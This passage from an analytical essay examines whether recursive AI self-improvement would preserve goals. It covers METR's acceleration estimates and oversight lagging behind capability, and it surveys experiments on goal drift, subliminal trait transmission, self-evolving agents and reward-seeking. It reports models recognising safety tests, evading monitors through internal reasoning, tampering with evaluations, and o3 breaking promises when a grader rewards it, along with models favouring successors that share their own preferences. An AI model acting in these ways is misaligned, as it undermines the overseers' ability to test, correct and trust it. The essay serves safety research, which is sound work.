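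In principle, β can come from a company's history. If software improves at a steady rate while the company keeps adding researchers and chips, the extra effort must be just enough to offset rising difficulty. Suppose algorithms became six times as efficient every year while labour doubled and research computing power tripled. Then

β = (0.55 ln 2 + 0.45 ln 3) / ln 6 ≈ 0.49

and the loop would amplify itself. If computing power had quadrupled instead, β would be about 0.56, and it would not. These growth rates are invented, but the sensitivity is real. An outsider would have to know a company's private spending on experiments quite precisely to say which side of the line it was on. METR had access to figures on headcount and algorithmic efficiency, but the detailed description of its data is among the redacted material.

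A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, published in July before the latest evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that the loop was below the threshold but approaching it. Because small changes can shift this estimate, it is reasonable to treat R as near 1, with large uncertainty on both sides.

Forecasters have reacted more strongly. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

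The main evidence for the change was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. The forecast therefore relies on much the same evidence as METR's assessment, plus assumptions about what happens next, so it does not separately confirm that the loop is strong. Cotra states the most important assumption, writing that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year *if* the acceleration compounds. In the table above, the acceleration compounds at company B and fades at company A.

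### Whether checking is keeping up

A doubled pace would be much less worrying if reviewers and safety testers sped up at the same rate as developers. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but neither METR nor Anthropic has published a comparable figure for how fast anyone can check them. The available evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that checking is falling behind.

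METR's assessment took eleven weeks, even though AI helped with the data analysis. At Anthropic's new pace, its models improved as much in that time as they previously would have in about twenty-two weeks. Two of the three unreleased models finished training during roughly the same period. METR would have had to finish in half the time to fall no further behind than before.

The public had also been relying on a low estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the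 public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Anyone outside the company who relied on that report had to wait until November for a better estimate, which adds to the overseers' delay.

Safety tests are also becoming less informative in one respect. A November study described in METR's index of notes, covering 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would elsewhere, so testers have to keep making tests more realistic to learn as much as before.

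IT之家 reports that Kaplan expects larger monitoring models to help catch specific misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation. Kaplan also accepts that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it down for a monitor to read. It is unclear whether larger monitors will make up for this lost visibility.

Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but probably not quickly enough for OpenAI to let pretraining accelerate as fast as it could. The post predicts that the main current methods of auditing alignment will get worse as models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the rate before 2026, but takes about five months at the recent rate.

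## What experiments show about AI systems keeping their goals

If AI systems kept their goals without help, the fact that checking is falling behind would matter less. In the earlier arithmetic, whether they do depended on r, the factor by which each generation multiplies the error it inherits. Nobody has measured r for AI systems that design their own successors, but several experiments have measured something similar over a long task, a training run or a chain of copied models.

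### Keeping a goal through a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before anything else) gave each agent a single goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news stories then pressed the agent towards a rival goal, such as profit, without ordering it to switch. The drift score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much less of its budget the agent put into stocks that served its goal than in a run without pressure.

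The experiment covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs for each condition. When the prompt only stated the goal, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Firmly reminding the agent that the stated goal was its only one greatly reduced the drift.

Firm instructions helped less when an agent had to switch goals. In a harder version of the experiment, the agent first pursued profit as a temporary means and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens, though it didn't always sell all the wrong ones. The agents seem to have been imitating their own past behaviour. Filling the gap with a long meaningless text caused little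 drift, but when the agent's earlier actions were replaced with nonsense, drift increased with the number of examples. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, which showed almost no drift after 30 rounds of pressure. The researchers then had these models take over the fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the original goal. In the hardest handover, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten rounds. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old holdings.

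Some models enlarged an inherited error and others repaired it, even though they all started from the same record. This is encouraging because it suggests that better models can have a lower r. But the correct goal stayed in the prompt, so an agent could always reread it. A successor that learns its goals from a drifted model's output may have no original to compare them with.

### Traits that pass from model to model

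In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A "teacher" model told to love cats continues lists of random numbers. The researchers throw out any answer that contains anything except numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. A reviewer who read this training data would find nothing wrong with it, but the student sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in a small Qwen model.

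Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in open models. It appeared when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model, but disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also largely disappeared when the student's system prompt differed from the one used in training. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the training prompt but in only 13% with an empty one, compared with 9% for the untrained model. These results make accidental transmission less likely. However, OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the GPT results may have a different explanation.

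Cloud and colleagues studied only one generation. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of a small Qwen model. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained with LoRA only on numbers that the previous generation produced. The first teachers mentioned owls every time the researchers asked them to choose an animal. Across three chains, the rate fell to 56% after one generation and 21% after ten. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

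After the first step, each generation kept an average of about 90% of the previous one's rate, so r was about 0.9. The decline slowed, and ten generations are too few to show whether the preference would ever disappear. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because those teachers produced plenty of usable data, so a typical chain might behave differently.

Fading is desirable only if the trait is unwanted. If the developers had wanted the models to prefer owls, the same result would mean that an intended goal had lost almost four fifths of its strength in ten generations. The chains moved back towards the original model, whether or not its preferences were the right ones.

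The trait also lasted longer than behaviour suggested. With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction associated with the preference. When the researchers added a student's difference to an untreated model's activity, that model mentioned owls in 19% of its answers with the empty prompt. A tester who used only that prompt would have wrongly concluded that the trait was gone.

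*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's traits grow stronger when each new model is trained on its predecessor's output. The researchers gave Qwen and Llama models one of seven traits, including flattery, misanthropy and superstitious optimism, and repeated the training for up to 20 cycles. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and a rise of at least 15 points by the fourth cycle or later counted as amplification. When the new models only imitated the old ones, traits usually held steady or faded. In one set of 270 runs, only 12 amplified a trait, and the writing usually deteriorated as the trait grew, as with a superstitious model that ended up producing mostly lucky emojis.

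The exception was training that taught each model to prefer its predecessor's answers over the original model's. When every cycle continued from the previous model, some traits grew to extremes, often while the writing stayed fairly coherent. The growth mostly stopped when every cycle restarted from the original model instead. The same trait could therefore have an r above or below 1, depending on how the researchers set up the training.

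The researchers had built in a constant push away from the original model, so the growth isn't very surprising. But a company might accidentally apply a similar push if it kept updating one model on ratings from users who enjoy flattery. Restarting worked as a repair, but it is harder to use in recursive self-improvement, where each generation is supposed to start from the improved model that the previous one produced.

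Successive commercial models provide rougher evidence. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares releases in the GPT, Qwen and Llama families and finds that their measured values cluster more tightly over the generations. Training a model to follow instructions tightened the cluster further but also moved its centre. As with Goertzel's metagoals, though, models can converge on the wrong values. The comparison is also limited to successors designed by people, not by the models themselves.

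### Agents that learn from their own experience

An agent can also change without being replaced by a successor. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that improve by retraining themselves, saving memories, making tools or reorganising their work. One coding agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on ordinary programming problems and wrote down the strategies it had learned. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the exercise and 54.4% when it could consult these notes, although nobody had tried to make it less safe.

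Smaller models that set and solved their own coding problems gradually became less safe over 200 training steps. A simulated customer-service agent changed much more suddenly. It behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it and began to associate refunds with good ratings. Its safety had collapsed by round 60, which an overseer extrapolating from the first 50 rounds would not have expected.

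The researchers' repairs helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate to 66.9%, which recovered 28% of the loss. In another experiment, reorganising a group of agents to write better code cut refusals from 36.3% to 5.6%, and adding a safety instruction raised them to 13.1%, which recovered about a quarter of the loss. Extra safety training for one of the self-taught models also failed to restore its original level.

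If every cycle of learning added the same loss and a repair then removed 28% of the accumulated loss, the remaining loss would settle at about 2.6 times what one cycle adds. That could be tolerable if each cycle added 2 points, but if it added 45, as the coding agent's three rounds did, the agent would eventually refuse nothing.

These agents changed themselves, which brings the experiments closer to recursive self-improvement than a chain of number lists. But the researchers' fixed programs determined how the agents could change, and the researchers mainly measured refusals and unsafe actions. An agent might refuse less often without having acquired a new goal, for example because its notes distract it from its earlier training.

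### What reinforcement learning spreads

The rewards in reinforcement learning come from a *grader*, usually an automatic program. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model act the same.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

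The models came from different stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. On 14 other coding tests about harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use, later models also sided with the grader more on average, though the trend varied by test. Training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests similarly raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

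Here the error grew during training meant to make the model more capable. The promise result compares only two stages of one training run, and companies normally add safety training before releasing a model. But this error may be unusually hard to repair. If a grader gives a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one the same score, more training with that grader does not push the reward-seeking model to become well-intentioned. And if developers penalise bad behaviour when they catch it, the model may only learn more about what graders can detect.

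Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how training can spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. They use the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, to predict that a trait will become more common if it tends to occur with success, whatever the reason. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user and happen to score slightly better. If each update multiplies the weight of flattering answers by 1.1 and leaves the others unchanged, their share rises from 50% to 52% after one update and to 87% after twenty. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models during reinforcement learning. The mechanism is much like competition between lineages of AIs, except that the competitors are possible answers from one model.

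Varied training may favour reward-seeking. If a model makes 1,000 attempts spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind has about 10 chances to earn a reward, while trying to please the grader can earn one in all 1,000. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is diverse enough. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij and colleagues (December 2026), similarly predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. These predictions come from mathematical models, but they suggest a trade-off, because varied training is also a natural way to make an AI more generally capable.

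### Asking a model to configure its successor

Omohundro expected an AI to build successors that share its own goals, while Christiano hoped that a corrigible AI would build successors that serve its overseers. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, gave five open models a version of this choice. In a hypothetical scenario, an operator asked the model to develop a more capable successor, and the model had to decide how to configure it. In 96% of answers, the models chose a successor that would follow the operator.

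The researchers also trained copies of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" means for an AI. The dialogues contained no wishes or instructions. Copies that had learned to identify with their goal, their preferences or their model family chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of answers. Copies that had learned to identify with their exact numerical parameters or with the running program, neither of which a successor could share, still chose the operator about 85% of the time.

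The 96% is weak evidence for Christiano's hope, and it seems to depend on the options the models were given. When the choice was between a successor with the model's own preferences and one with different preferences, the untrained models chose their own in 98% of answers. All of these were multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, so they show models' stated choices, not what models would do with real control over a training run.

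### A direct test over many generations

The table shows how far each kind of experiment is from a chain of AIs that design their successors.

| Experiment | Longest chain | Who decided how the next system would be made |
|---|---|---|
| Investment agents | One handover to another model | The researchers |
| Owl preference passed on through numbers | 10 generations | The researchers |
| Seven traits passed on through text | 20 generations | The researchers |
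| Self-improving agents | One agent, changing repeatedly | The agent, within a fixed procedure |
| Belief tests on o3 | One training run | OpenAI |
| Questions about a successor | One imaginary successor | The model, from a list of options |

A direct test would give a model real control over part of its successor's development, such as choosing and writing the training data while ordinary software runs the training. Tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents still struggle to complete whole research projects alone, so partial control is a sensible place to start. Using small models would make 20 generations affordable. Each generation should also be more capable than the last, because the worry is that goals will change as ability grows.

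The researchers could measure r by running lineages in pairs. One lineage would start with the intended goal and the other with a known error, such as 20 points on a fixed test. Every generation adds new errors to both, but subtracting one score from the other cancels out the average new error. The gap between the lineages then shrinks or grows by a factor of r each generation.

| r | Gap at the start | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 |
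|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 7.2 |
| 1.05 | 20 | 26 | 33 | 53 |

The test would need many pairs of lineages, because random differences between them would not cancel out in a single pair. It would also need starting errors of several sizes. If corrigibility is an attractor only for AIs that begin close enough to it, a gap of 5 points might close while a gap of 40 widened.

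Some lineages should have no review. In others, each model could audit its successor, people could audit the successor instead, or every generation could restart from the same original model. Comparing these lineages would show which arrangement lowers r, and whether an AI auditor catches errors it shares with the model it audits. Researchers should also correct some lineages halfway through. If they cut an error from 20 points to 5 and it returned to 20 within a few generations, the correction would have left the source of the error in place.

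The tests must stay out of the lineages' training data, or the models may learn to pass them. Given the results of the owl experiment, researchers should vary the system prompt and examine internal activity as well as behaviour. Given those of the o3 experiment, they could also vary what each model believes about its grader. Vo and colleagues propose continuing a chain after its models stop showing the trait, to find out whether a model that doesn't appear to have the trait can still pass it on.

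Researchers could then repeat the test with larger models. If r rose from 0.7 in the smallest model to 0.9 in the largest, every chain they measured would be stable, but the trend would be a reason not to let a much more capable model design its successor without review.
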